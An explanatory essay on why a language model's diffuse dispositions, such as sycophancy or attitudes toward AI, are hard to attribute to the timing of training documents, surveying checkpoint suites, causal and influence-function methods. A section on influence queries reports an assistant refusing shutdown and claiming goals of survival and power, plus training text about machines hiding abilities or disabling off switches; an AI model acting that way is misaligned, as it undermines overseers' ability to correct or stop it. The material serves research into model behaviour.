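# Why diffuse dispositions in language models are hard to trace to the timing of training documents

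## Training order, checkpoints and diffuse dispositions

Developers train a large language model to predict text. A training program splits documents into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the model predict each next token in a stretch of text, and compares the predicted probabilities with the token that followed. It then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. After hundreds of billions of tokens, this produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Developers then turn the base model into a chat assistant through post-training, whose stages are supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

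People who study language models often want to know which training texts produced a given behaviour. One method is to find when the behaviour appeared during training and examine the text processed just before that point. This works well for a single distinctive passage but badly for toxicity, sycophancy (going along with a user whether or not the user is right) or an attitude toward AI, partly because of how the relevant data are distributed over the course of training.

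Each training step updates the model's weights once, based on its combined prediction error over a batch of text sequences. Developers normally shuffle the data first and go through it roughly once, so each text is used at one step, in the same batch as a thousand or more unrelated sequences. Many recent runs add mid-training, a late stage on a different and usually more curated mix, but the order within each stage is still close to random. The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that step. A training window consists of all the batches between two successive checkpoints.

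Most developers publish neither their intermediate checkpoints nor their data order. In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) examined fourteen earlier models and found only four (GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and Pythia) whose pretraining sequence an outsider could reproduce. Of the four, only Pythia was designed for this purpose. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained sixteen models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, half on a public English collection called the Pile and half on a deduplicated copy, using the same data order for every model size. They also released a tool that shows the contents of every batch.

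Each Pythia model trains for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which is about 2.1 million tokens per step and roughly 300 billion in total. Each model has 154 checkpoints. One is the untrained network, ten fall within the first 512 steps, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart. The standard Pile is slightly larger than the run, so models trained on it don't complete a full pass. Models trained on the smaller, deduplicated copy make about one and a half passes, so they see some texts at two different points in training.

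Two other suites offer much the same. *OLMo* (2024) reports that its models came with more than 500 checkpoints, saved at 1,000-step intervals, and with tools for inspecting the data used at each step. For Amber, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues pooled and shuffled all their sources, divided them into 360 equal chunks and released 360 checkpoints. They also released the optimiser states, so others can resume training from any checkpoint.

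| Suite | Sequences per batch | Tokens per batch | Checkpoints | Tokens per training window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1,024 | 2.1 million | 154 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo 7B | 2,048 | 4.2 million | more than 500 | 4.2 billion |
| Amber | 2,240 | 4.6 million | 360 | 3.5 billion |

These suites and their successors remain the standard material for such work. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), for example, uses Pythia, Amber and two later OLMo generations. The last column of the table indicates the difficulty. Neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 1,024,000 sequences apart, and if they behave differently, any of those sequences may have contributed to the difference.

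### A single text with a known date

Timing does help to explain the effect of a single text, but a text's place in the training run is a poor guide to whether the finished model can recite it. Biderman and colleagues count a string as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, produces the next 32 exactly. They found that text from late in the run was hardly more likely to be memorised than earlier text. They had expected late text to have an advantage, because they thought a model works new text into its internal representation gradually and has less time to do so with late text. Memorised sequences appeared at an even rate throughout the run, close to what a Poisson process (events occurring at random at a constant rate) would give. Seeing what happens at the moment of exposure requires watching the model step by step.

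In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed training from OLMo checkpoints, with the optimiser state restored and the original data in its original order, but inserted the passages into certain batches. They inserted forty passages ten times each, 100 steps apart. They inserted another forty ten times each, in a new paraphrase each time, and the last forty only once.

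Fifteen test sentences per passage, each missing its ending, measured what the model had learned through the log-probability it gave the correct ending at every training step. Some test sentences copied a sentence from the passage, some paraphrased one, and some required combining several.

The log-probability of the right ending jumped right after the update that contained the passage. It peaked some steps later, because the optimiser carries part of each update forward into the following ones, and then sank as training went on with other text. For the decay Chang and colleagues define retainability, the share of the gain that survives t steps after the peak that follows the last exposure:

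R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the ending, and "before" means before the first exposure. R starts at 1 and falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of t. In the 7-billion-parameter model resumed at 500 billion tokens, the slope for copied sentences was 0.25 when the passage had recurred word for word and 0.21 when it had recurred in paraphrase. Each tenfold increase in elapsed steps therefore erased between a fifth and a quarter of the original gain.

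For the word-for-word case, the fitted line reaches zero after about 100 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps, but this extrapolates far beyond the 1,500 steps of the follow-up. On the same line, about a third of the gain remains after 1,000 steps, the usual distance between public OLMo checkpoints. Someone with only the checkpoints could therefore still detect ten repetitions of a passage, though the gain would have fallen from its peak by the next checkpoint.

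The experiment's design made it easier to trace what the model learned to particular documents. The experimenters chose when those documents appeared in training, and the probes stayed close to their text. The entities were fictional, so no earlier document could have taught the model about them. However, the experiment measured only probabilities, so it doesn't show how far they must rise before the model writes the fact.

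*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of fact tracing which found that the training examples with the most effect on a factual answer are not always the ones that state the fact, although the gap narrows in larger models. So even for a real fact, the date on which the model processed the passage that states it may be the wrong date to look at, or one of several.

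### What makes a disposition diffuse

Here, a disposition is a tendency that shows across many prompts. Unlike a memorised sequence, a diffuse disposition is shaped by many scattered documents, none of which contributes much alone. Whether a particular trait fits this description is an empirical question.

A memorised sequence comes from one source or a handful of copies, but the text that might bear on a model's attitude toward AI is spread across far more documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote a blocklist to remove such text from a training corpus, covering general discussion of AI and sinister non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. This figure is rough, because a keyword filter probably catches a lot of harmless product news and may miss relevant text that uses none of the listed words, but even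 a tenth of it would be an enormous number of documents. For sycophancy, it is not obvious what a relevant document would look like. It might be an interview, a customer-service transcript, or a forum thread in which someone gives way.

Exposure to a memorised sequence also ends, so a researcher can compare the stretches of training before and after it. Exposure to diffuse material has no such boundary. If only one sequence in a thousand bears on some trait, a Pythia batch contains one such sequence on average, about 64% of batches contain at least one, and every training window contains around a thousand. If the share Tice and colleagues flagged is treated loosely as a share of sequences, there would be about 95 per batch. The only checkpoint from before exposure is the untrained network, which produces noise.

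Chang and colleagues argue that a fact accumulates in the weights when it recurs before the gain from the last exposure has worn off, and is forgotten if the gaps are longer. If dispositions behave similarly, which their experiment does not test, then text that recurs every step or two would build up a trait gradually, without a jump or decay to mark any one exposure.

The memorisation test prompts the model with the opening of the text being tested, whereas a trait score uses prompts that resemble no source document in particular. For example, one of Tice and colleagues' questions asks the model to design its successor and choose whose values the successor should serve, and the training text that bears on the answer might be a film synopsis. Chang and colleagues' probes show that the signal weakens as the test prompt becomes less like the training text. The immediate gain was largest for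 copied sentences, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for sentences that combined several statements. Prompts that test a disposition are even less like the relevant training text than those combined sentences.

### Scoring a base model that cannot chat

To follow a disposition through training, a researcher needs a trait score, which is a single number for each checkpoint that measures how strongly the model shows the disposition on a fixed set of prompts. Most tests of assistants grade the model's reply to a question. A base model may respond to a question with more questions, so these tests need adapting.

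Toxicity is the easiest to measure because it requires no conversation. The usual procedure gives the model the start of a sentence, samples several continuations, and has a separate classifier rate each one. The score is the average rating or the share of continuations rated above some threshold. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) measures rudeness and malice in a similar way, using a second language model to grade each continuation from 0 to 100.

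Researchers can also compare probabilities instead of sampling outputs. In the related case of gender bias, Biderman and colleagues counted how often Pythia assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its less stereotyped counterpart. The resulting curve was noisy over training, and they left open whether the bias really fluctuated or the benchmark was unreliable. The same uncertainty affects any attempt to match changes in a trait score to training dates.

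For sycophancy, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, use multiple-choice questions. They present each question twice, once bare and once with a line above it such as "I think the answer is B", and both prompts stop just after the word "Answer:". They then read the model's probabilities for the option letters. The gap is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the push is how much of the gap the suggestion removes:

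push = gap(bare) − gap(with suggestion)

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and another answer 10%, and that these become 50% and 40% when the prompt suggests the other answer. The gap in log probability falls by 1.86, from 2.08 to 0.22, but the model's top answer stays the same. A test that counted only changed answers would record no sycophancy. Studies of base models have disagreed on whether they are sycophantic, and Yao and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to measures that mix how far a suggestion moves a model with how firmly the model held its original answer.

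Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, instead imitate a conversation in plain text with the labels User and Assistant, a format that base models can continue. The user describes a small moral episode, and the experimenters write the assistant's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the assistant has to give its verdict again. The score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the two words at that point. Capitulation is the probability of a reversal after disagreement minus the probability after the neutral remark.

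Without the subtraction, OLMo-3 7B would have looked very pliable at the end of its first pretraining stage, when its average reversal probability was 0.46 after the neutral control remark alone. Huang and Cai also flag checkpoints that fail simple questions with known answers, because a score is meaningless if the model cannot follow the text.

Attitudes toward AI are harder to measure, and the best-developed score measures what the model expects an AI to do, which is slightly different. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned action and a misaligned one that would serve goals such as avoiding shutdown. They told the model that it was an AI assistant and counted how often it picked the misaligned action, averaging over eight prompt formats that varied the wording and the order of the options. They had included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in mid-training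 to make the format familiar. Scores for checkpoints from a run without this preparation may partly reflect trouble with the format.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares checkpoints of the OLMo-3 and Apertus models and finds that they switch back and forth between ways of responding, such as reciting memorised patterns and following the pattern in the prompt, while scores on common benchmarks stay stable. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens generalised consistently better than the one at 4.9 trillion. Similar switching could make a trait score jump between two checkpoints without any change in the supply of relevant text.

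### Activation directions

All the scores so far come from the model's output, but dispositions can also be measured inside the model. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long vector of numbers, called its activation. Some dispositions correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors, which researchers find by taking the difference between two average activations.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted the method to base models. An assistant can simply receive the instruction to be malicious. For a base model they describe a character, Alex, who means harm, set up a situation (Alex finds his neighbour's wallet), and let the model continue. A contrasting description gives a harmless Alex. A judge model discards continuations that are incoherent or fail to show the intended trait. For the rest they average the activations at one layer over all generated tokens,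 and subtract:

v = mean activation (trait) − mean activation (opposite)

Whether v has anything to do with behaviour is then open to test. During generation they add a multiple of it to the activation h at that layer:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

The factor μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so a given strength c means the same thing at every checkpoint. If this intervention, called steering, makes the continuations more malicious by the judge's grading, the direction affects the trait and isn't merely correlated with it.

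The same direction can also score text that the model didn't write. One runs a document through the model, averages the activations at the chosen layer, and projects that average onto the direction, (mean activation) · v / ‖v‖. A high value means that the document puts the model in a state similar to the one in which it produces the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues list filtering unsafe training data among the established uses of such directions. The method is appealing for tracing because a projection can pick up a flattering or hostile document that contains none of the expected keywords.

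The direction changes during training. At the earliest checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B that yielded a direction, its cosine similarity with the final one was only about 0.3 (1 would mean identical, 0 unrelated). Before that checkpoint, the model wrote too poorly for the method to work. Projections from different checkpoints are therefore not on the same scale, and anyone comparing documents across training windows should score them all with one fixed model. A high projection also doesn't establish influence, which is how much the model's output would change if the document were added or removed. For example, a novel full of flatterers may have a very high projection but barely change the weights.

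## The formal argument: why one document's date says little

Between two checkpoints, a model usually gets better at predicting almost all text, including text it wasn't trained on. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore overstates what the model learned from any one sequence. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this with difference-in-differences, a method economists use to estimate things like the effect of a law that applies in only some regions. The method works well for memorisation, but dispositions don't meet its requirements.

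### Difference-in-differences on Pythia

Take a sequence that the model trained on at step g, and a later checkpoint c. Lesci and colleagues define its memorisation as the log-probability that checkpoint c gives the sequence, minus the log-probability it would have given if training had left the sequence out. Nobody can observe the second number, because the model without that sequence doesn't exist. They estimate it with the help of sequences from the Pile's validation set, which Pythia never trained on:

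M(g, c) = [Y_read(c) − Y_read(g − 1)] − [Y_held(c) − Y_held(g − 1)]

Y_read is the average log-probability of the sequences from step g, Y_held is the same average for the held-out sequences, and g − 1 is the last point before the model trained on the sequences from step g. If those sequences gain 50 and the held-out sequences gain 45, the estimate of memorisation is 5. This estimate is an average over all the sequences from step g, so even here the method supports no causal claim about a single sequence.

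The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that the model's predictions on the sequences from step g would have improved as much, on average, as those on the held-out sequences if the model had not trained on the former. Random shuffling makes this plausible. The assumption can hold even when one group is easier to predict, for example because the developers removed duplicates from only one of them. The second, no anticipation, is that training on a sequence has no effect before it happens. This holds because a training program doesn't act on batches it hasn't processed yet, whereas people may react to a law when it is announced.

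A researcher could also compare the two groups at checkpoint c alone, but that comparison is usually noisier because some sequences are much more predictable than others. Subtracting each group's score at the earlier checkpoint removes most of this variation.

Pythia's checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so Lesci and colleagues treated all the batches in the window between two checkpoints as if the model had read them at once. They sampled 100 sequences from each window and 2,000 from the validation set. They then scored these sequences with models of six sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 96 checkpoints covering the first pass through the deduplicated Pile.

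Memorisation just after exposure was strongest early in training and fell along with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. After exposure, memorisation faded and then levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no detectable retention. By the end of the first pass, the effect of many windows was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and memorisation was strongest for the last windows. Biderman and colleagues had found almost no advantage for late text in the same models. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the statistical approach and the measure, since log-probability can detect small gains that never lead to exact recitation.

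### What changes when the outcome is a disposition

In the formula above, each sequence has its own outcome, which is how well the model predicts that sequence, but a trait score describes the whole model. If a researcher replaces Y with a trait score S, both brackets become S(c) − S(g − 1), and the estimate is zero for every document at every date. Dropping the second bracket leaves only a before-and-after comparison, which credits the document with the effects of all the other training in the window. Test prompts close to the document's content would give each document its own outcome again, but they would measure what the model learned about that content rather than a general tendency.

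There is also no control group. Lesci and colleagues could use text that Pythia had never trained on. The equivalent for a disposition would be a stretch of training without any relevant text, but diffuse material leaves no such stretch. A researcher could compare windows with more relevant text to windows with less, but would then have to assume that the score would have changed in the same way in both if their content had been the same, even though they come at different points in training.

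Researchers studying exact recitation often do without a control group because they assume that the model would never have produced the string without training on it. Lesci and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for long, complex strings. A trait score has no comparable baseline. A model that had never processed a particular hostile forum thread would still produce some toxic continuations, and finding out how many would require training that model.

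The remaining problem is that training on one document changes the model's behaviour on others, which statisticians call interference. Lesci and colleagues describe a related method, in which researchers train many models with and without a given sequence, and state that it assumes the sequence has a negligible average effect on how the model predicts any held-out sequence. This is close to true for memorising a random web page. A disposition, however, consists of effects on text and prompts other than the training document. If a batch of flattering dialogues makes the model more likely to flatter everywhere, it also changes the log-probability of held-out dialogues, and the second bracket subtracts that change. In the numerical example, any contribution to a disposition would be mostly in the 45 that the method discards, along with everything else the model learned from the window.

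The missing control is the trait score of a second model trained without the document. Retraining for every document would take too much compute, but researchers can approximate the result.

### Removing one document from one step

The usual approximation, called an influence function, uses only the finished model's weights. It assumes the order of the data makes no difference, so two identical documents get the same score even if the model processed one at the start of training and the other at the end. It therefore can't answer questions about timing. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates a quantity that does depend on the training step, called trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence. It is defined by removing a document z* from the batch at step s and repeating the rest of the run with the same batches in the same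 order. The influence is the resulting change in the final model's loss (its prediction error) on some test text. A positive value means the loss is higher without the document, so the document helped.

They approximate this change without repeating the run:

influence ≈ η_s · ∇ℓ(θ_T, z_test)ᵀ · [(I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1} H_{s+1})] · ∇ℓ(θ_s, z*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z*, z_test | the training document and the test text |
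| s, T | the step that used the document, and the total number of steps |
| θ_s, θ_T | the model's weights just before step s, and at the end of training |
| η_k | the learning rate at step k |
| ℓ(θ, z) | the loss on text z of a model with weights θ |
| ∇ℓ | the gradient: how much the loss changes as each weight increases |
| H_k | the Hessian: how the gradient of batch k changes as the weights change |
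| I | the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is |
| ᵀ | a transpose; here it turns the final multiplication into a dot product, which gives a single number |

Read from right to left, the formula traces the effect of removing the document through the run. At step s, the document would have moved the weights by −η_s ∇ℓ(θ_s, z*), so removing it displaces them by δ = η_s ∇ℓ(θ_s, z*). At the next step, the displaced model processes the same batch as the original, but its slightly different weights change the gradient by Hδ. The update therefore changes the displacement from δ to δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)δ. Each later step applies its own factor of this form. The final dot product with the test gradient converts the remaining displacement into a change in test loss.

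Each factor shrinks the displacement in directions where the loss curves upwards and leaves it unchanged where the loss is flat. The date of exposure affects the displacement through the learning rate at step s, the model's gradient on the document at that step, and the number and content of the later factors. None of these can be fully worked out from the date alone.

This quantity also avoids the first difficulty with difference-in-differences, because a trait score can in principle replace the test loss. The score has to vary smoothly with the weights, so it could be the difference between two log-probabilities but not a count of toxic continuations.

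### How later documents replace an earlier one

Wang and colleagues make the role of later documents explicit in a result they call Theorem 2. They replace each Hessian with a simpler matrix built from the gradients of the individual examples in the batch, which they call the generalised Gauss-Newton approximation. Write E(z*) for the part of a document's effect that survives in the final weights, so that its influence is ∇ℓ(θ_T, z_test)ᵀ E(z*). Then:

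E(z*) = η_s ∇ℓ(θ_s, z*) − η_s Σ_k Σ_z [∇ℓ(θ_k, z)ᵀ ∇ℓ(θ_s, z*)] · E(z)

The sums run over every later step k and every example z in that step's batch. The first term is the document's original push on the weights. The formula subtracts from it the surviving effects of later examples, each weighted by the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of z*. The dot product is large when the two documents push the weights in the same direction and near zero when they are unrelated, so similar later documents account for most of the subtraction.

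Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an early document about quantum computing. The document has little influence on the final model if many similar ones follow, but keeps most of its influence if it remains one of only a few. This is because a model that missed the early document would make larger errors on the next one about the same subject, and so learn more from it. In forgetting, by contrast, unrelated training overwrites what the model learned. Here the model may still know everything the early document taught, but it would have learned the same things from the later documents anyway.

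The result depends on several approximations. The formula assumes that removing a document changes the weights only slightly. It also describes plain stochastic gradient descent, but Wang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW. That optimiser rescales each weight's update according to its recent gradients. The Gauss-Newton step drops part of the curvature. To make the gradients small enough to store, Wang and colleagues compressed them and treated each layer separately.

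To test the method, researchers retrained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, leaving out one of 100 randomly chosen examples each time. For a small convolutional network, the rank correlation between estimated and true influence was 0.82 when the example was removed from one pass over the data and 0.68 when it was removed from all ten. Ordinary influence functions showed very weak correlations in the same kind of test. No comparable check exists for a language model, because each retraining would take too much compute.

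### When influence is high during training

Wang and colleagues then applied the method to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that they trained on 1% of the Pile. For each batch, they averaged the influence of its examples on the final model's loss on Pile validation text and divided the average by the learning rate at that step. Influence was very high during a brief warm-up phase, roughly the first 2,000 steps. It then dropped and stayed low for a long period before rising gradually until the end of training.

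They explain the early peak by the size of the gradients, which are large at first and shrink quickly, so the later steps never fully cancel the early ones. After the warm-up, gradients stay about the same size, and the main difference between two documents is how much training follows them. A document from the middle of the run is followed by many more documents that can replace its effect than one from the end is.

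Lesci and colleagues also found an advantage for late text and attributed it to the falling learning rate. The two explanations are compatible, because a lower learning rate brings each factor (I − ηH) closer to the identity, so late steps remove less of the effect of earlier updates.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three passes and tested it on one of the training passages, which was about a military video game. After the first pass, the most influential training text was one about the history of war, rather than the identical copy of the test passage, which the model had processed during the low-influence stretch. After the second and third passes, the copy was the most influential. So after the first pass, the date of even an exact copy would have been a poor guide to what had most affected the model.

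The pattern is not universal, since the late rise disappeared when an already pretrained GPT-2 model was trained further on the Pile. The measurements are also of general prediction error, and a toxicity or sycophancy score might be most sensitive at other times.

### A worked example of dilution

In a simplified case, suppose all the documents relevant to some trait have the same gradient, and all other documents have gradients at right angles to it. Each later relevant document then removes a fixed fraction of an earlier one's remaining effect. If that fraction is 0.1%, the share left after n further documents is:

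share left = 0.999ⁿ

A document keeps 99% of its effect after 10 more relevant documents, 37% after 1,000, and about 0.005% after 10,000. The Pythia run has more than 140 training windows. If each contained 1,000 relevant sequences, a document would lose nearly two thirds of its effect within one window and almost all of it within ten.

In this calculation, every document has the same initial effect. In practice, the initial effect should shrink too, because a model has less to learn from the five-thousandth document of a kind than from the first. Suppose the trait score starts at 0, and each relevant document closes 0.1% of the remaining distance to 1. After 1,000 documents the score is 0.63, and after 10,000 it is 0.99995. Someone comparing checkpoints would see most of the change in the first tenth of the relevant documents and might conclude that those documents were responsible.

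Removing an early document leaves 9,999 documents, exactly as removing the last one does, so the final score falls by about 0.00000005 either way. An early document moves the score more when it is added, but more documents follow to make up for its absence, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. The score did move on a particular date, but that date gives no information about which document the final score depends on.

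Adding up the effects of single documents can greatly underestimate their combined effect when many of them can replace one another. In the same example, the 10,000 individual effects sum to less than 0.0005, but removing all the documents would take the score from almost 1 to 0. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating the value of a whole dataset by summing over its examples, but warn that their approximation may become less accurate for large groups.

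### What the example leaves out

Real documents don't all change the trait in the same direction. Text that opposes the trait can also weaken the effect of earlier documents, and unrelated text can do so through ordinary forgetting.

Documents can also reinforce each other. An explanation of what flattery is might help a model learn from subtler examples later, and the later text would then increase the effect of the earlier one. The simplified example excludes this by construction. The Gauss-Newton approximation also largely excludes it, because its matrices have no negative curvature, so with small learning rates the displacement as a whole can never grow. Theorem 2 is therefore weak evidence against reinforcement.

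The effect of one document on a model's predictions about another also changes during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that learns which features belong to which living things. It separates animals from plants first and mammals from birds later. While it was learning the first distinction, training on "dog" improved its predictions for "sparrow", since both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made those predictions worse. Influence peaked when the network learned a new distinction.

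They found related changes in Pythia, using a measure of how strongly the losses on two tokens vary together when the weights change slightly around a checkpoint. One case is induction, in which a model continues a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. The influence of these repeated patterns on one another began to develop around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. Opening and closing brackets helped the model predict each other very early in training, but this relationship soon reversed. These are features of syntax, and it is an open question whether text about AI or text containing flattery behaves similarly. If it does, a document's influence could depend on its date in a way that the dilution example can't represent, and two documents with the same content but different dates could have opposite effects.

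### Dating by group or by stage

The argument applies only where similar documents are plentiful. Under Theorem 2, a document with few others like it keeps its influence, so it might still be possible to date a trait that came from a small, unusual set of texts. For a diffuse disposition, we can infer little about a single document's influence on the final model from its date, or about which document mattered from a change in the trait score.

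Neither conclusion holds for large groups of documents. In the worked example, removing one document has no visible effect, but removing all of them eliminates the trait, and removing the first 5,000 delays it by 5,000 documents. An experimenter who controls when a whole category of text appears could measure that delay.

It may also be possible to date training stages. In their small network, Lee and colleagues removed an example only during short periods of training. The loss on related examples changed most when they removed it at the estimated peak of its influence. They also trained a small language model with extra weight on repeated patterns. This sped up the development of induction much more when they added the weight as the ability was starting to form than when they added it earlier.

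Wang and colleagues report something similar for general prediction error. They selected training batches whose gradients matched those of validation text. Doing this only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from doing it throughout training. Such experiments can show that a category of text matters more at one stage than at another without identifying any single document as the cause.

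## Influence estimates: how widely a behaviour is spread over documents

The dilution example assumed that thousands of interchangeable documents shape a disposition. Researchers can check this on real models with influence functions, which can rank millions of documents by their effect on one output. Influence functions ignore the order of the training data, but they scale to much larger models than the trajectory-specific estimate of Wang and colleagues does.

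### What an influence function estimates

Suppose a model's weights θ* minimise L, the sum of the losses on all training documents. At the minimum, the gradient of L is zero. If one document z now counts with a small extra weight ε, the minimum moves to the point where

∇L(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(θ, z) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε shows that the weights start to move in the direction −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z), where H is the Hessian of L. Let f be the output of interest, usually the log-probability of a particular completion after a particular prompt. The influence of z on f is then

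influence(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z)

Setting ε to 1 corresponds to adding another copy of document z, and setting it to −1 to removing z. A positive influence means z makes the completion more probable.

The order of the data doesn't appear in the formula because L is a sum, which is the same in any order, and because the formula uses gradients only at the final weights. This would be correct for a model that had reached a unique minimum, since any order would lead to the same weights. But developers stop training language models before they reach a minimum, and many settings of the weights give about the same loss, so H may not have an inverse.

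In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore replace H with a Gauss-Newton matrix plus a small constant on the diagonal, which always has an inverse. The estimate then instead approximates the effect of training the finished model slightly further on z, with a penalty for changing its weights or its outputs on the training data. In effect, the method treats every document as if the model were trained on it after training had ended.

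### Scanning millions of sequences

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four research models at the AI company Anthropic, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier work had 300 million. An approximation called EK-FAC made the inverse matrix practical to compute by treating each layer separately and building each layer's matrix from much smaller ones.

They still needed a gradient for every candidate document, and computing these for the whole corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining. Instead, they scanned a sample, at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens in most experiments, and used each gradient for many queries (prompts with fixed completions) at once.

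In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues also plotted the highest scores for eight queries in the 52-billion-parameter model. Values above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1. An influence of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole completion by e, or about 2.7.

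They infer that the model learned these completions from many sequences together, because a completion contains far more information than any single sequence supplied. For example, if a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of one quarter, the log-probability of the completion is about −69. A sequence with an influence of 0.1 changes that by less than 0.2%.

Influence is also sparse, meaning that a small share of sequences has much more of it than the rest. It can still be spread over many documents, because a small share of a large corpus is many sequences. In a scan of five million sequences, the top 1% is 50,000. If the same share held in a shuffled run with Pythia's batch size, each batch would contain about ten of these high-influence sequences and each training window about 10,000.

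Grosse and colleagues discarded sequences with negative influence before computing these percentages. They suspect that this makes their figures understate how concentrated the influence is, and they know of no good correction. Suppose a million sequences each shift the log-probability by 0.00001, half of them up and half down, while another thousand each raise it by 0.005. The small effects cancel almost completely, so the thousand sequences account for nearly all of the net change. But discarding the negative effects leaves small effects that add up to 5, as much as the thousand sequences contribute, so the measured share of the thousand is only about 50%.

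Individual scores can also be low when the relevant texts are nearly identical. As a check, the experimenters used six famous passages that the model could recite, and the top-ranked sequences always contained the passage. The highest score was 0.452 for a section of the Gettysburg Address and 0.009 for the opening line of *Anna Karenina*. The web has many copies of both, so one more makes little difference. The evidence for variety comes from reading the ranked lists, which often contained quite different kinds of text for ordinary completions.

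### Shutdown and AI role-play

A few of the queries express something close to an attitude toward AI. In one, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings such as "continue existing" with the query but otherwise had little to do with it, including one about Anglican bishops in colonial America.

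For the 52-billion-parameter model, the sequence with the highest estimated influence was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. Another sequence described a man close to death in a desert. The second doesn't mention AI, so searching for AI by keyword or topic label would have missed it.

Three other queries show the same difference between the models. The numbers in brackets are influence scores.

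| Query | A high-ranking sequence, 810 million parameters | A high-ranking sequence, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rejects a deal that trades some harmlessness for helpfulness | An online comment on parody that contains "race to the bottom" (0.681) | Advice on designing agents that explore without doing damage (0.126) |
| The assistant plans paperclip production as a superintelligent agent | The word "paper" repeated (0.910) | Speculation about machines that hide their abilities to preserve themselves (0.075) |
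| The assistant describes its goals as survival and power | Instructions for a Minecraft server (0.229) | An article on why a robot might disable its off switch (0.088) |

The scores are lower for the larger model in all three examples, but that is too few to show that behaviour becomes more diffuse with scale.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the role-play probably comes from imitating stories and descriptions of AI rather than from planning, but they call the evidence weak. If the model had learned to plan, the influence might be spread over so many examples that none would reach the top of the list. The same problem affects any diffuse disposition, because a list that ranks documents by their individual effect may leave out most of the text responsible.

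The influence scores are also limited as evidence about dispositions because each query concerns one fixed completion, whereas a disposition appears across many prompts. The completions came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the scores describe smaller models before fine-tuning. The scores can therefore help explain how a model became able to produce such a response, but not why the assistant produced it rather than another. Grosse and colleagues also validated their estimates against the further-training quantity described above, because retraining without individual sequences would have taken too much compute.

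### Influence at different stages of training

A Gauss-Newton matrix can't represent learning that requires several parts of a network to change together, and Grosse and colleagues give the formation of induction as an example. Lee and colleagues avoid such a matrix by computing the covariance between the losses on two examples across many sampled settings of the weights around a checkpoint. A positive covariance means that training on one example helps with the other.

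Their explanation for peaks and changes of sign starts from a model that is about to learn a new distinction. Some of the sampled weights then belong to the old solution, with probability p, and the rest to the new one. The covariance of the two losses is

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within each solution + p(1 − p) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ

Here Δᵢ is the difference between the old and new solutions in their average loss on i. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the solutions are equally likely but less than 0.05 when one has a probability of 95%, so the last term peaks in the middle of the transition. It is positive if the new solution predicts both examples better and negative if it predicts one better and the other worse. The first term can also change sign, because two examples may help each other under the old solution and interfere under the new one.

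This derivation describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its connection to ordinary training is a gap in the theory, so the support has to come from experiments. When they retrained their small network without one of the eight animals and plants in its data, the changes in loss followed the estimated influence over time. Removing "dog" for 100 passes over the data worsened the network's predictions for "cat" most around pass 3,000 and improved them most around pass 6,000.

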